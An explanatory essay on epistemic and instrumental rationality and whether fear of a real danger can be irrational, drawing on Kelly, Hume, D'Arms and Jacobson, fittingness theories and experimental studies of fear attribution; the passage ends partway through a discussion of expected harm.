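# Epistemic and Instrumental Rationality, and Whether Fear of a Real Risk Can Be Irrational

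## What is the difference between epistemic and instrumental rationality?

People judge beliefs, decisions and, more contentiously, emotions as rational or irrational. Philosophers commonly distinguish two kinds of rationality. A person is epistemically rational when she believes what her evidence supports, with as much confidence as the evidence warrants. She is instrumentally rational when she takes suitable means to her goals, given what she believes. The two usually go together, because people with accurate beliefs tend to get more of what they want, but they can conflict. Someone who calls a fear irrational may have either kind in mind.

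A man refuses to walk on a frozen lake while his neighbours skate on it. People do fall through ice and drown, so the danger is real, but his sister calls his fear irrational. She may mean that he thinks the ice is more likely to break than his evidence suggests, which is a complaint about epistemic rationality. She may mean only that the fear harms him, since he spends every winter weekend alone on the shore. That is a complaint about instrumental rationality, which concerns his goals. Or she may roughly agree with him about the odds but think he is far more frightened than they warrant. How to classify this complaint depends on whether emotions have their own standards of rationality.

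### Belief, credence and evidence

To believe something is to take it to be true. People are often less definite than that, so philosophers also speak of credence, which is how probable a person takes something to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The man on the shore may have a credence of 0.3 that the ice will break without believing outright that it will. Evidence is the information a person has that bears on whether something is true, including what she has seen, measured or been told by others. If two people have different evidence about the same sheet of ice, different credences may be rational for them.

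Much of the recent discussion starts from two definitions in Thomas Kelly's 2003 paper, *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*. A Harvard seminar handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), presents them together. For Kelly, people show epistemic rationality when they believe claims that their evidence strongly supports and refrain from believing claims that are improbable on that evidence. Instrumental rationality is "the rationality which one displays in taking the means to one's ends". The epistemic definition covers only outright belief. For questions of risk, where few people have an outright belief either way, the natural extension is that credence should match the strength of the evidence. If the man's evidence supports odds of one in a thousand that the ice will break, a credence of 0.3 is much too high, even though he is right that it could break.

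Means can be "suitable" given a person's beliefs even when those beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) has an example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. Mixing it with tonic fits her goal and her belief, although on one common view she has no reason to drink it. Since instrumental rationality, as defined above, is a matter of fit between goals, beliefs and actions, she is instrumentally rational but badly misinformed. The same goes for a man who is convinced that the ice will break and walks the long way round the lake to stay dry. The detour is sensible given his belief, even if he has little evidence that the ice will break.

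### False beliefs and badly supported ones

In ordinary speech "irrational" often serves as a stronger word for "wrong", and the two need separating. Four people at the lake show why.

Ana drills a hole in ice that is too thin to hold anyone. She measures three centimetres and concludes that the ice would break under her. Ben comes to the same conclusion because he has drawn an unlucky card. Both beliefs are true, but only Ana has evidence for hers.

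On another day the ice is thick. Carla believes it is thin because she has just read a new notice from the lake warden closing the lake for thin ice. The warden has mixed up two lakes, so her belief is false, although her evidence supports it. Dan has measured the ice at thirty centimetres and watched a car drive across it, but he still believes it would break under him because he dreamt that it did. His belief is also false, and he has strong evidence against it.

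Carla is rational but mistaken, while Ben is irrational but right. Showing that a fearful belief is irrational therefore requires looking at the evidence the believer had, rather than at how things turned out. If nobody falls through the ice all winter, that alone does not show that Carla was irrational.

Having good evidence for a belief is not enough to make it rational either. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, describes a person who has strong evidence that today will be a bad day but believes it purely out of a gloomy temperament. Kelly argues that the belief is irrational because it is not based on the evidence. One sign of what a belief is based on is what would make the person give it up. In another of Kelly's cases, someone hears that Smith has won the lottery, drives over to congratulate him and ask for money, and finds him living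 in a mansion. When Smith says that the lottery story is false, the visitor still believes that Smith is rich, because that belief is based on the mansion rather than the rumour. This matters for fear because frightened people can often cite a true statistic. If someone would stay just as sure of the danger after learning that the statistic was wrong, their belief was not based on it.

### Where the two kinds come apart

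Kelly's best-known illustration is a film he has not yet seen. He avoids finding out how it ends because he does not want to know. He has a practical reason to avoid this evidence, and he believes nothing that his present evidence counts against, so the two kinds of rationality do not conflict here. Kelly points out that someone might even make a habit of investigating further only when the evidence so far is unwelcome. She would probably end up with more agreeable beliefs than other people, while still believing at every moment exactly what her evidence supported. In *Online Papers*, his annotated list of publications, Kelly calls good reasoning a "hybrid virtue" because the choice of what to investigate should be judged by one's goals, and the conclusions by the evidence.

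Epistemic and instrumental rationality can conflict when somebody gives away an ending. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses a version of this case devised by the philosopher Charles Côté-Bouchard. Max has missed the finale of his favourite series and plans to watch the repeat after work. A colleague, assuming he has seen it, shouts that a character dies. If the colleague has never misled him, Max now has excellent evidence for something he would much rather not believe. It would serve his goals better if he could disbelieve it, but epistemically he ought to believe it.

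In other cases a false belief would benefit the believer. Kelly imagines an athlete who has overwhelming evidence that she will do badly, but who would perform better if she thought more highly of her abilities. That higher opinion would go against her evidence, so her realistic belief is epistemically rational even though it hurts her.

Richard Foley, an epistemologist whom Kelly quotes, holds that the benefit can make the inflated belief rational all things considered, even if it is not epistemically rational. Kelly disagrees. He first distinguishes the belief from the steps someone takes to acquire it. Hiring a flattering coach might be sensible for the athlete, but the belief that the coach produces could still be irrational.

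Kelly's main argument is that a reason makes a belief rational only if the person holds the belief for that reason, and that nobody holds a belief for the reason that holding it is useful. His example is an agnostic who accepts Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the better bet. She attends services and keeps company with believers until she believes too. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power. She knows her belief is now dangerous, but she does not stop believing. Had the despot arrived while she was still trying to believe, she would simply have stopped trying. Usefulness was therefore her reason for trying to believe, but not her reason for believing. Kelly does not claim that this is a proof, but he thinks it moves the burden of argument onto people like Foley. He also extends the conclusion to regret, desire and fear, where it is more contentious.

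### Is there really only one kind?

Many philosophers suspect that epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality. On this view, called epistemic instrumentalism, people ought to follow their evidence because doing so serves an end. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, by Brössel, Eder and Huber, starts from a passage in which W. V. Quine calls the study of how people should form beliefs "the technology of truth-seeking". Willoughby, who holds a form of the view, notes in its favor that it explains why anybody should bother with evidence without positing special facts, beyond the natural world, about what one ought to believe. Instrumentalists disagree about which end counts. Some mean the specifically intellectual goal of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, while others mean whatever the person happens to want.

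Kelly's 2003 paper contains the standard objection. If reasons for belief came from goals, a person without the relevant goal would have no reason to believe what her evidence supports. But people often lack the relevant goal. Kelly does not care whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, or whether Hubert Humphrey, a former American vice president, was an only child. He would prefer not to have a true belief about the ending of the unseen film. Good evidence on any of these matters would still give him a reason to believe what it supports, so that reason cannot come from his goals.

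One reply is that people do have the missing goal. Perhaps everyone wants the truth about everything, at least a little, but other wishes sometimes outweigh it. That might explain the film case, but the Harvard handout raises the question of what the competing wish could be in the case of trivia. Or perhaps belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone who has beliefs has that aim. Kelly responds that the heart's function is to pump blood, but it does not follow that everyone with a heart has the aim of having one that pumps blood.

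Hilary Kornblith appealed more broadly to whatever goals a person has. Accurate beliefs help her pursue them, so anyone who wants anything has a reason to care about truth. This is hard to deny as a general observation, but Hannon and Woodard reply in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity* that it does not cover every belief. Someone who decides, on no evidence, that Central Park has 1,765,920 blades of grass is open to criticism, even though the number is unlikely to matter to any of her plans. Adam Leite shifted the argument from single beliefs to policies, arguing that people do better overall if they accept norms that favour good evidence. Willoughby answers with a dilemma. If the policy gives a person instrumental reasons in a particular case, she already had those reasons without it. If it gives her none, any remaining reason is not instrumental.

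Willoughby also thinks that critics make too much of these cases. Max probably does have a reason to believe his colleague, since he will not want to offend him, look odd, or miss a promotion for looking odd. Without any such wishes, Max would have hardly any goals, and philosophers' intuitions about a person like that may not be worth much. This seems right about Max but is less convincing about Humphrey's siblings.

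Brössel and colleagues argue that evidence provides a reason to believe relative to the goal of truth, so their account does not need a goal that everybody shares. They compare evidence with the odds on a lottery ticket. If buying the ticket maximises expected winnings, there is a financial reason to buy it, but a person has an actual reason to buy it only if she cares about money. Their example for belief is a man who has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful but knows he would be better off trusting her. It would be epistemically rational for him to believe she is unfaithful, but given what he wants, he may have no actual reason to. Kelly would object that rationality that does not depend on a person's real goals is not instrumental. Brössel and colleagues can at least explain why it sounds odd to say "I have overwhelming evidence that the ice is thin, but no reason to think so".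 Truth is the default goal of belief, and listeners assume it unless told otherwise.

More recent replies appeal to the goals of groups. Michelle Dyke argued in the journal *Noûs* in 2021 that the aims behind epistemic reasons belong to communities of people who reason together. Kelly's indifference to Humphrey would then be irrelevant, because the goal was never his alone. As Hannon and Woodard report, it is difficult to explain why a community's goal should give any one member a reason. Their own version does not claim that it does. People depend on one another's word for most of what they know and cannot check it all, so communities press their members to follow shared rules of belief and withdraw trust from those who do not. The rules apply to Max because others may properly hold him to them, whether or not he has any reason of his own to comply. This implies that a person can be under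 an "ought" without having a reason, which Hannon and Woodard accept but many philosophers find unsatisfying.

Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that instrumentalists who start from individual goals have particular trouble explaining why people sometimes deserve blame for believing badly. *Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?* (2025) examines whether the social version's appeal to collective goals can explain the seemingly unconditional authority of epistemic rationality. Kelly's examples appear to defeat the simplest form of instrumentalism, which holds that a person's own wishes determine what it is epistemically rational for her to believe. The versions of Brössel and colleagues and of Hannon and Woodard withstand these examples largely by dropping that claim.

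### What the dispute changes for fear

Suppose the man on the shore puts the chance of the ice breaking at three in ten when his evidence supports one in a thousand, and tells his sister that he would rather overestimate than drown. On Kelly's view, his credence is irrational regardless of this preference. Brössel and colleagues would also call it epistemically irrational, but add that he may have no actual reason to correct it. Foley would allow that it could be rational all things considered. On Hannon and Woodard's view, his neighbours may fault him for it and trust his warnings about ice a little less. These theories differ over how much authority his sister's complaint has over him and what kind of reason, if any, he has to change his mind. But none of them makes the fit between his estimate and his evidence depend on what he would like to believe.

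The man's excuse is also weaker than it sounds, because he can be careful without the inflated estimate. Kelly allows that practical reasons can justify supposing for planning purposes that an unlikely event will happen, if being unprepared for it would be a disaster. The man can plan as though the ice will break, by carrying a rope or staying ashore, and still put the chance at one in a thousand.

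The frightened man also differs from Kelly, who is indifferent to Humphrey. People who are afraid of the ice usually want very much to know whether it will hold, because their safety depends on it, so most cases of fear include the goal that is missing from Kelly's examples. The exceptions are people who would rather not know, such as a patient who leaves a test result unopened, or who prefer a comforting estimate to an accurate one. For everyone else, following the evidence about a danger is also a fairly good way to stay alive. This doesn't settle how frightened the man should be once he has the odds right, because his fear is neither an estimate of the odds nor an action he chose.

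## Can an emotion be rational or irrational?

The fear felt by the man on the shore is neither an estimate nor a choice, so some philosophers conclude that it is neither rational nor irrational. On their view, his sister must be complaining about something else, such as his beliefs or his lonely weekends. Others hold that an emotion can be right or wrong about its object, much as a belief can.

### Judging the beliefs behind the feeling

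The classic argument that emotions are neither rational nor irrational comes from *A Treatise of Human Nature*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume holds that reason concerns truth and falsehood, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. In his view, a passion (his word for emotions and desires alike) represents nothing. He writes that his anger refers to other things no more than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. He concludes that a passion cannot contradict reason. People may call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, Hume insists that, strictly speaking, only the judgement is unreasonable.

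The comparison with thirst is hard to accept for fear. If the man's sister asks why he is afraid of the lake, he can cite a crack in the ice to justify his fear as well as explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) makes a similar point about anger, which people defend by citing someone's disparaging tone. Nobody could justify the taste of chocolate that way. Hume also expected passions to yield as soon as a person sees that the belief behind them is false. They often do, but many people still fear flights they do not believe are dangerous.

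Hume's wording also causes a problem because his first test depends on whether the belief is false. It would therefore condemn Carla, who trusted the warden's mistaken notice, and clear Ben, whose correct belief about the ice came from an unlucky card. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, proposes a version that avoids this. He first says that an emotion is not rational if it rests on mistaken beliefs, then corrects this to beliefs formed in bad ways. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a forum post that disputes his view, quotes his example of an iron approaching your face. Your fear is at fault if you believe the iron is hot when it is cool, and your calm is at fault if you believe it is cool when it is hot. The definition applies to calm as well as fear, which is an advantage over the popular idea that a rational person is unemotional.

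However, the iron example and the definition do not quite agree. Suppose a hidden lamp makes a cold iron glow orange. Taken literally, the example implies that your fear is at fault, because the iron is cool. But you formed your belief that the iron was hot sensibly, so there is nothing to criticise under the definition. The definition seems the better guide, for the same reason that Carla was rational.

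A deeper problem is that the effects of an irrational belief are not usually irrational themselves. Dan believes, because of a dream, that thick ice will break, and worrying about it may give him a stomach ache. His belief is irrational, but nobody would call the stomach ache irrational. Anyone who judges fear by the belief behind it needs to explain why fear is different. Examining a person's beliefs also won't reveal every mistake in their emotions. If a woman knows that a hot iron is about to touch her face and finds this mildly amusing, something has gone wrong with her reaction, even though she believes nothing false and has weighed her evidence correctly.

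### Is usefulness the only standard?

*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* argues that, because emotions differ from beliefs, we should not judge them by epistemic standards at all. Yudkowsky had remarked that no theorem of probability theory proves that he should appear cold and expressionless, and the post replies that none proves that anyone should feel sad when their prospects worsen. It says that epistemic rationality is a property of beliefs, and that applying it to emotions is a "type error", a programmer's term for using an operation on the wrong kind of thing. Emotions can then be judged only by instrumental rationality. For example, sadness about a high "P(doom)", forum shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, can make a person less productive at reducing the danger and tempt her to talk herself into a lower estimate.

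The example is plausible, and it includes a risk that the beliefs-only view tends to leave out, namely that a painful emotion can corrupt the belief it started from. But usefulness is an odd standard to use alone. One commenter on *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* noted that people do not generally call a state of the world rational because it helps them achieve their goals. For example, rain helps farmers, but people don't call it rational.

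A footnote to the post also somewhat weakens its conclusion. It lists other pairings that probability theory cannot prove: fear with a likely and large loss, anger with harm that another agent causes, and curiosity with a chance to learn something useful. Readers recognise these pairings immediately. Curiosity about a likely and large loss might be harmless, but curiosity without any fear would look like a failure to grasp the loss. The lack of a proof may show only that the standard behind these pairings does not come from probability theory.

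Another contributor to the forum debate suggested that the answer depends on whether one treats the emotion as a behaviour or as a statement. Suppose someone loses her job, knows that this is bad for her, and feels happy. If she treats her happiness as a behaviour, it is rational as long as it serves her values, which it probably does. If she treats it as a statement that things are going well for her, it is irrational, because she would not be justified in believing that. But a feeling resembles a behaviour only to the extent that the person controls it, so someone who is happy at a funeral because a prankster drugged them has not made an irrational choice. A feeling is also a statement only under some interpretation, and the happiness about the job might instead mean that nothing more can be done, so she can relax.

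This explains how two people can argue over whether a feeling is rational while asking different questions. It is less convincing when it treats the content of a feeling as something the person assigns on reflection. Although happiness about a lost job can be interpreted in several ways, it is hard to interpret fear of an animal running towards you in a way that leaves out danger.

### Representing the world and serving one's interests

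In *The rationality of emotions* (1979), Ronald de Sousa argued that even philosophers who weren't hostile to emotion had left it out of their accounts of reason because they assumed that rationality is limited to calculating means. Emotions seem to have more to do with ends, so decision theorists could treat them only as disruptions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on de Sousa's later work, distinguishes between cognitive and strategic rationality. Cognitive rationality concerns how well an emotion represents the world and how it relates to the person's other evidence-based assessments. Strategic rationality concerns whether the emotion leads to actions that promote the person's interests.

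On this account, an emotion ascribes a property to its object. Fear ascribes danger, anger a slight, and sadness a loss. The emotion is fitting if its object really has that property, so fear of a shark swimming alongside you is fitting. If the shark is actually a harmless but realistic remote-controlled replica, your fear is unfitting because nothing in the water is dangerous, but it is still warranted because everything you can see indicates danger. The encyclopedia adds a third standard, coherence with the person's own beliefs. Someone who fears flying and believes it is dangerous meets this standard, even though the encyclopedia counts the fear as unfitting because accidents are so rare.

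An emotion can succeed strategically while failing every cognitive standard. A customer who has lost his receipt rages at a shop assistant, who is intimidated into accepting the return. The assistant has not slighted him or appeared to, but the anger gets him what he wants. An emotion can also meet the cognitive standards but fail strategically, as when a man panics in a burning house. His fear is fitting and warranted, and his desire for safety is sensible. But he ignores the fireman's directions, runs for the nearest door, forgets that it leads to the one part of the house without an exit, and dies.

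### One fear, four standards

People also often criticize emotions on moral grounds, and this criticism does not reduce to any of the standards so far. A case from *On the rationality of emotion regulation* (2021) shows how the four standards relate. A hungry mountain lion is stalking a lone hiker, who sees it and is afraid. Trembling, she drops a pot on a rock, and the noise scares the lion away. The paper classes her fear as fitting, warranted and beneficial. Her fear would also be open to moral criticism if a child were walking with her and seeing her terror would give him nightmares for years.

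| Standard | A fear meets it when | The hiker's fear meets it because | It would fail if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | its object really is dangerous | the lion is hungry and is stalking her | the lion were a lifelike model |
| Warranted | the person's evidence supports regarding the fear as fitting | she can see the lion | she had noticed nothing and was simply in a nervous mood |
| Useful | it serves the person's goals or well-being | the dropped pot drives the lion off | she froze and could not back away |
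| Morally good | there is no moral objection to feeling it, or it does her credit | it harms nobody else | it would terrify a child in her care |

In the case of the nervous mood, the lion is still there and her fear still fits, but only by luck. *On the rationality of emotion regulation* illustrates such luck with a woman who passes the same rubber snake every day. Nobody would criticise her for jumping the first time. If she is still frightened after weeks of walking past it, something is wrong, even on the day when a live and very dangerous snake has taken its place and her fear is correct by accident.

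The moral failure in the last row doesn't affect the other rows either. The child's presence gives the hiker a moral reason not to be terrified, but the lion is just as dangerous and her fear may still save her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of a book by the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, gives the similar example of a racist or sexist joke, which may be funny although there are moral reasons not to find it funny.

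### Why "this fear does you no good" does not mean "there is nothing to fear"

D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel. They find this mistake throughout moral philosophy. As D'Arms explained to Scarantino (2016) in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, a loyal friend should perhaps be angry rather than amused at a cutting joke about you, but that does not make the joke unfunny. A nurse cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound would do better not to feel disgust, for the soldier's sake, but the wound is still just as disgusting.

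People can make the same mistake with usefulness instead of morality. Suppose an eccentric offers the hiker a million pounds to be afraid of a teaspoon. She has an excellent reason to want the fear and to try to bring it about, but the teaspoon is still harmless. Philosophers often use a threat instead of a bribe. In Roger Crisp's example, an evil demon will inflict severe pain on someone unless he prefers a saucer of mud. The threat gives him a good reason to prefer the mud if he can, but it doesn't make the mud any more valuable. As Nye puts it in *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, the demon's threat does not bear on whether the attitude is fitting.

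Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *The Strike of the Demon*, called the resulting puzzle the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. They stress that a reason of the wrong kind may be satisfactory as a reason. It is wrong only in that it doesn't show what the attitude's object is like. The problem also arises without a demon. If desiring happiness makes people less likely to get it, they have a reason not to desire it, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* observes, this clearly does not show that happiness isn't desirable.

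Some philosophers go further and deny that bribes and threats are reasons for the attitude. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* describes, the demon provides a reason only to try to desire the mud, just as Pascal's wager provides a reason only to try to believe. Kelly's argument about the agnostic and the despot belongs with this view. Both sides can agree that the demon doesn't make the mud any more desirable, and that point is enough to deal with fear.

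A woman is about to have an operation that kills one patient in fifty. She lies awake, and her brother tells her that the fear does her no good. He is probably right, but he is talking about what lying awake does to her, and he would be equally right if the operation killed one patient in two or one in a million. His remark is therefore not evidence that the danger is small, though it may well be a reason for her to take a sleeping pill or watch a film. To show that she has little to fear, he needs to say something about the operation, for instance that nearly all the deaths were among much older patients.

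A fear's usefulness also doesn't show that the danger is real. Parents who tell their children that a monster lives in the river may produce a very useful fear, but there is no monster. In one special case, the harm a fear does is relevant to the danger, but it makes the fear more warranted, which is the opposite of what the brother intends. A climber whose legs shake from fear on a narrow ledge is more likely to fall, so her harmful fear gives her more reason to be afraid.

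Remarks like the brother's may not even be comforting. *The good fit* (Yao, 2023) quotes D'Arms and Jacobson, who hold that prudential considerations about fear or anxiety are "often counterproductive", and that thinking about whether an emotion fits can govern it more effectively. They offer this as an observation rather than an experimental finding.

Yao accepts that bad consequences and broken moral rules do not make an emotion inaccurate, but thinks that D'Arms and Jacobson attribute the fallacy to arguments that do not commit it. One of their cases is a brave warrior in a battle that must not be lost. Fear would not help him act well, so they think it best to say that he is unafraid even though his situation is truly fearsome. Virtue would then require him to avoid a fitting emotion. Yao replies that Aristotle, whose ideal of virtue is at issue, would describe the warrior differently.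 For Aristotle, courage includes fearing the right things, and if the brave man fears this death less, he does so because a noble death really is less fearsome. On this conception, accuracy is part of virtue, so we can legitimately infer that a fear is accurate from the fact that a virtuous person would feel it.

A person's character can also be evidence about whether to trust an emotion. Yao borrows a case from Iris Murdoch in which a woman looks down on her daughter-in-law as vulgar and noisy, then reminds herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. A man who knows he has panicked over every mole he has found has a similar reason to distrust his alarm about the latest one. This is a fair qualification, since facts about the frightened person are sometimes relevant. It does not help the brother at the bedside, because he has mentioned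 only how the fear harms his sister, not any flaw that would make her a poor judge of danger.

### Judging what nobody chose

A commenter on *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* objected that people don't choose their feelings as they choose their actions, so calling a fear irrational might be as pointless as calling someone's height irrational. If correct, this objection would undermine all of the assessments above.

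The objection has little force against judgements of fit. Calling a fear unfitting means saying that its object is not dangerous, and that does not depend on whether anyone chose the fear. The same is true of belief. Dan cannot simply decide to stop believing his dream about the ice, but his belief is still irrational. Choice becomes important when the critic blames a person for being afraid, or for not doing anything about her fear.

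How much people can influence their emotions is partly an empirical question. One person in the forum thread said that we can influence them even if we can't edit them directly. The reply was that we can do so only by influencing what we want or believe, and therefore very little. *On the rationality of emotion regulation* summarises work by the psychologists James Gross and Ross Thompson, who list more options. A person can avoid a situation, for example by steering clear of an offensive colleague, or change it, for example by hiding her political art before her conservative in-laws visit. She can also turn her attention elsewhere, reinterpret what is happening, or suppress the expression of an emotion once it has begun. Only reinterpretation obviously works through belief. The paper acknowledges that these methods do not work in every situation.

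The paper's main example is a hospital nurse whose disgust at rotting wounds and mucus is usually fitting, but embarrasses his patients and puts his job at risk. He knows this from his colleagues and his performance reviews, yet he has not learned to manage his disgust. The paper calls him imprudent and regards this as a form of irrationality. It does not say the same of Archie, an elderly man who curses loudly over his failed carpentry, because he has no way of knowing that his anger does him more and more harm. His shouting scares off the neighbours who come to shovel his snow or bring him pies, and one who had meant to warn him about the broken branch that later wrecks his porch roof.

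Archie's case shows that whether an emotion is useful is a separate question from whether the person feeling it is instrumentally rational. His anger is harmful without being a failure of rationality on his part. Similarly, the hiker's fear saved her life, but she deserves no credit for good planning, because she did not mean to drop the pot. Saying that a person's fear is bad for her criticizes her only if she can see that it is and could do something about it.

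Anyone who sets out to change an emotion also has to decide what to aim for. D'Arms told Scarantino that most research on managing emotions concerns utility, such as feeling better or getting along with people, but that he also wants to be ashamed only of what is actually shameful. These aims can conflict. Someone who laughed sincerely at her boss's joke may later realise it was weak, and be glad she pleased the boss but disappointed in her own taste. D'Arms also asks how far people can make their fear more responsive to what they think about dangers, and says the subject needs more study.

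### What people say about Tom and the poodle

Philosophers may be wrong to assume that other people care whether an emotion is fitting. In *Feeling the right way*, Díaz and Reuter examined whether fit matters to ordinary judgements about fear. In their first study, 239 people recruited online read a short story and answered questions about it. In one story, Tom starts to tremble while walking to work. He feels distressed and nervous, his palms sweat, and he quickens his pace. Half of those who read it learned that a big unleashed pitbull had rushed up and followed him. The rest learned that he had met a little poodle on a leash, which wagged its tail. Other participants read about a different character in either a dangerous situation or a harmless one.

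Participants then rated their agreement with the statement that the character "is afraid" from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The average was 6.68 when the situation was dangerous and 5.39 when it was harmless, although the descriptions of the character's feelings were identical. In the harmless condition, 31 of 119 people rated the statement at or below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 of 120 in the dangerous condition. When asked whether the character *should* be afraid, participants gave average ratings of 5.85 in the dangerous condition and 1.88 in the harmless one.

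Another explanation is that readers doubted Tom's fear because they assumed he did not really think the poodle was dangerous. Díaz and Reuter therefore repeated the study with 229 people and stated in both versions that the character considered the situation dangerous. The gap narrowed to 6.80 against 5.93, but did not close. How much it narrowed depended on the story. The average in the harmless condition was 6.28 for the poodle story and 5.53 for a second story, about someone whose office is being cleaned. Díaz and Reuter suspect that readers thought a poodle might be dangerous to some people, but that an office cleaning would be dangerous to nobody.

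The results suggest that people use the danger of a situation as a clue to whether someone in it is afraid. But most participants agreed that the character in the harmless situation was afraid, so they did not treat danger as a requirement for fear. They also had firm views about when a person should feel fear, which makes it hard to claim that ordinary speakers regard it as a mere sensation.

Nobody asked the participants whether the fear was rational, and the "should" in the statement they rated is ambiguous. Tom's fear of a friendly poodle is unfitting, but it is also unwarranted, since he can see the leash and the wagging tail, and it is useless to him. Low ratings for "should be afraid" could reflect any of these faults. To separate them, a researcher would need cases like the replica shark, where the fear is warranted but unfitting, or the burning house, where it is fitting but disastrous.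 Even a clear result would show only what people think about fear, not whether they are right.

### Is fit a matter of epistemic rationality?

Warrant is a closer parallel to epistemic rationality than fit is. A fitting emotion is usually compared to a true belief, and a true belief need not be rational, as Ben's lucky guess shows. A person is therefore irrational if their emotion is unwarranted, but not merely because it is unfitting. The swimmer who flees from the replica shark has an unfitting fear but has reasoned faultlessly, whereas the woman with the snake has a fitting fear based on faulty reasoning. The encyclopedia's placement of fit under cognitive rationality is slightly misleading because it suggests that a fitting fear is like a well-supported belief.

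Whether evidence alone can settle when fear is warranted depends on what danger is. D'Arms points out that people can choke on cherries, and that a madman might attack anyone who goes outdoors. If such possibilities made a thing dangerous, everything would be dangerous. So the possible harm must pass some threshold of severity and likelihood. D'Arms imagines a rational alien without emotions, who would fully understand harms and probabilities and adjust its behaviour smoothly to them, but would not see why humans set the threshold where they do. He concludes that to call something dangerous is to say that it merits fear. Two parents may agree on the probability and severity of concussions from heading a football but still disagree about whether heading is dangerous for children, which on his view is a disagreement about whether it merits fear.

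Many people find this backwards, since it seems natural to say that fear fits a thing because the thing is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel objection about value in general. But people who think danger comes first still have to say where the threshold for danger lies, and they can't settle that with more statistics about concussion. Yao adds that any view of what merits fear relies on contestable commitments about what is good, even if that good is only physical safety.

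This is the best argument for treating fit as something other than a branch of epistemic rationality, although philosophers who do so understand it in different ways. De Sousa eventually recognised an "axiological" rationality, concerned with value, beside the cognitive and strategic kinds. *Czy emocje mogą być racjonalne?*, a Polish study of his work, connects it with his idea that emotions are a kind of perception of value. Selim Berker makes a broader claim, which Howard (2023) reports in *Notes to Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*. He argues that fittingness belongs to a third family, separate from those of "ought" and "good". McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, take fittingness as basic and explain reasons in terms of it, so they do not have to define it by reasons and then exclude the demon's reasons. These last two proposals concern attitudes in general, so they do not by themselves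 distinguish emotion from belief.

In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Affective Engagement*, Pál Wallin rejects the assumption, shared by most of this debate, that emotions represent their objects. Wallin argues that emotions express what a person cares about and is committed to, and that whether an emotion fits can depend on everything that matters to that person. Wallin agrees with Hume that passions are not copies of anything but, unlike Hume, allows that they can be fitting or unfitting. This view also implies that the same ice might merit more fear from one skater than from another who faces an identical risk.

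The sister on the shore can criticize her brother's fear without settling all this. If she accepts his odds but still finds his fear far too strong, she means that a risk of that size does not merit so much fear. She cannot prove this with a drill or by counting his lonely weekends.

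## How much fear does a real danger call for?

The man's sister thinks the ice merits some fear, but much less than her brother feels. Two terms from D'Arms and Jacobson, which Fritz uses in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, make her complaint more precise. An emotion has the wrong shape if its object lacks the feature the emotion ascribes to it, as when someone is anxious about a harmless insect. It has the wrong size if the object has the feature but the emotion is an overreaction or an underreaction. The sister thinks her brother's fear is the wrong size.

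People often defend a fear by saying that the risk is real. This is a good answer to someone who thinks there is nothing to fear. The man can point out that people drown under ice, which shows that his fear has the right shape. But he could say this whether he felt slightly uneasy or was too frightened to look at the lake, so it doesn't show which reaction the ice merits. Similarly, the fact that people hardly ever fall through is a reason to be less afraid, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to fear.

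Fear can also be too weak. Fritz imagines learning for the first time that there is a significant chance of massive ecological disaster, and feeling only the slight twinge that comes from watching a niece who is likely to stub her toe in the playground. The twinge is the right kind of response but far too weak. Fritz thinks that anyone who counts only excessive anxiety as a mistake would need to explain the asymmetry. If the faintest anxiety matches even the greatest threat, it is unclear why the most extreme anxiety should not match even the slightest. People may complain more about extreme anxiety because it usually does more harm to the person who feels it, but that harm affects whether the anxiety is useful, not whether it matches the threat.

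In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason makes proportion a condition of fit, so an emotion of the wrong strength is unfitting even if it has the right kind of object. It is clearer to separate fit from proportion and say that the man's fear fits the ice but may be disproportionate to it.

### What makes one danger greater than another?

To show that her brother's fear is disproportionate, the sister needs some idea of how great the danger is. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, report a definition that is standard in professional risk management. It equates a risk with its expected disvalue, which is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. Suppose that losing a hand counts as 1 unit of harm and spraining a wrist counts as 0.01 units. One skater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a hand, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of spraining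 a wrist. Their expected harms are:

- lost hand: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- sprained wrist: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

If fear should match expected harm, the two skaters should be equally afraid, but the one who might lose a hand seems to have more to fear.

The units here have to measure harm rather than money. Losing £100,000 may be much more than a hundred times as bad as losing £1,000, because a family could lose its home. In that case, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the larger loss has a greater expected harm than a 1 in 10 chance of the smaller one, and calls for greater fear under the formula. The skaters are a harder case because the figures already account for how much worse it is to lose a hand.

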